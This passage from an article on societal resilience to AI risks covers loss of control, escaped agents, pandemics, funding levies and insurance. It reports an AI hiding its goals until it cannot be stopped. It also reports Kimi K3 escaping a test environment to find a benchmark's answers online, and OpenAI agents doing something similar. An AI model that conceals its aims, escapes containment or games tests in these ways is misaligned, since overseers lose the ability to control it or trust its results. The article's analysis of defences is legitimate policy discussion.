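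They have a strong argument about loss of control. All three steps assume that people are still in charge after an attack, which would be false if, as Kokotajlo fears, an AI hid its goals until nobody could stop it. A superintelligence might also turn the defenders' own AI tools against them. Bernardi and colleagues include loss of control to AI decision-makers among their examples, but they define adaptation as reducing the harm from a given capability. If AI improves faster than society can adapt, the defences will always be designed for an earlier model.

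Resilience is more useful against weaker systems that escape. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, escaped a test environment in August to look for a benchmark's answers online. When OpenAI's agents did something similar in July, Hugging Face shut them out after two days. Well-protected networks also make it harder for an escaped system to get money or computing power, which could give people more time to notice it.

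Defence is also weak wherever attacking takes far fewer resources than defending. A software company can send one fix to millions of computers, but no one can update human bodies that way. A new virus could spread around the world in weeks, while a vaccine takes months to develop and longer to manufacture. Better air filters, stocks of masks and early detection would slow a virus, but the attacker would still have the advantage.

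| Risk | How well resilience covers it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cybercrime and fraud | Well | Victims can usually restore data and recover from losses |
| Failure of an AI service that banks or hospitals use | Well | Operators can keep a second supplier or a manual alternative |
| Escaped AI agents of roughly today's ability | Partly | Defenders can remove them, but may notice late |
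| Attacks on power and water systems | Partly | Old equipment is hard to patch, and a long failure can kill |
| An engineered pandemic | Partly | Screening may stop some attempts, but nobody can reverse the deaths |
| A government or company using AI to seize power | Hardly | The people responsible for the defences may be the ones abusing them |
| Loss of control of superintelligence | Hardly | Nobody may be left in a position to respond |

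### Who would pay?

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has made the largest promise. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience. A commitment of the same size that the foundation announced in October 2025 also covered health research, so the part for resilience may be much smaller. Because the foundation's wealth comes from OpenAI, it may also be slow to fund work that would embarrass the company.

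Much of the work and expense falls on people who had no say in releasing a model. Maintainers sort through the reports, hospitals buy new equipment, and customers pay higher prices. Labs could pay for repairs as well as discoveries, for example by funding a maintainer's time whenever they send a batch of findings. A 1% levy on the current annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI would raise about $1 billion a year. It would not apply to foreign developers of open-weight models, whose products cause some of the expense, so taxpayers would still have to cover part of it.

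Insurance could make careless companies pay more. An insurer that covers a hospital against cyberattacks can demand backups and prompt patching, and charge more if the hospital doesn't comply. This works for losses that affect a few customers at a time, but a flaw in widely used software could produce thousands of claims at once. Since 2023, the Lloyd's of London market has required its cyber policies to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks. Governments would have to cover the largest losses, as some already do for terrorism.

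Insurers and defenders need to know what has gone wrong elsewhere, but the state reporting laws leave out most near misses. Companies can also warn each other voluntarily. In December the House of Representatives was considering only a brief extension of the main American law on sharing information about cyberattacks, according to the news site The Record. Renewing it for longer would cost little and wouldn't require China's agreement.
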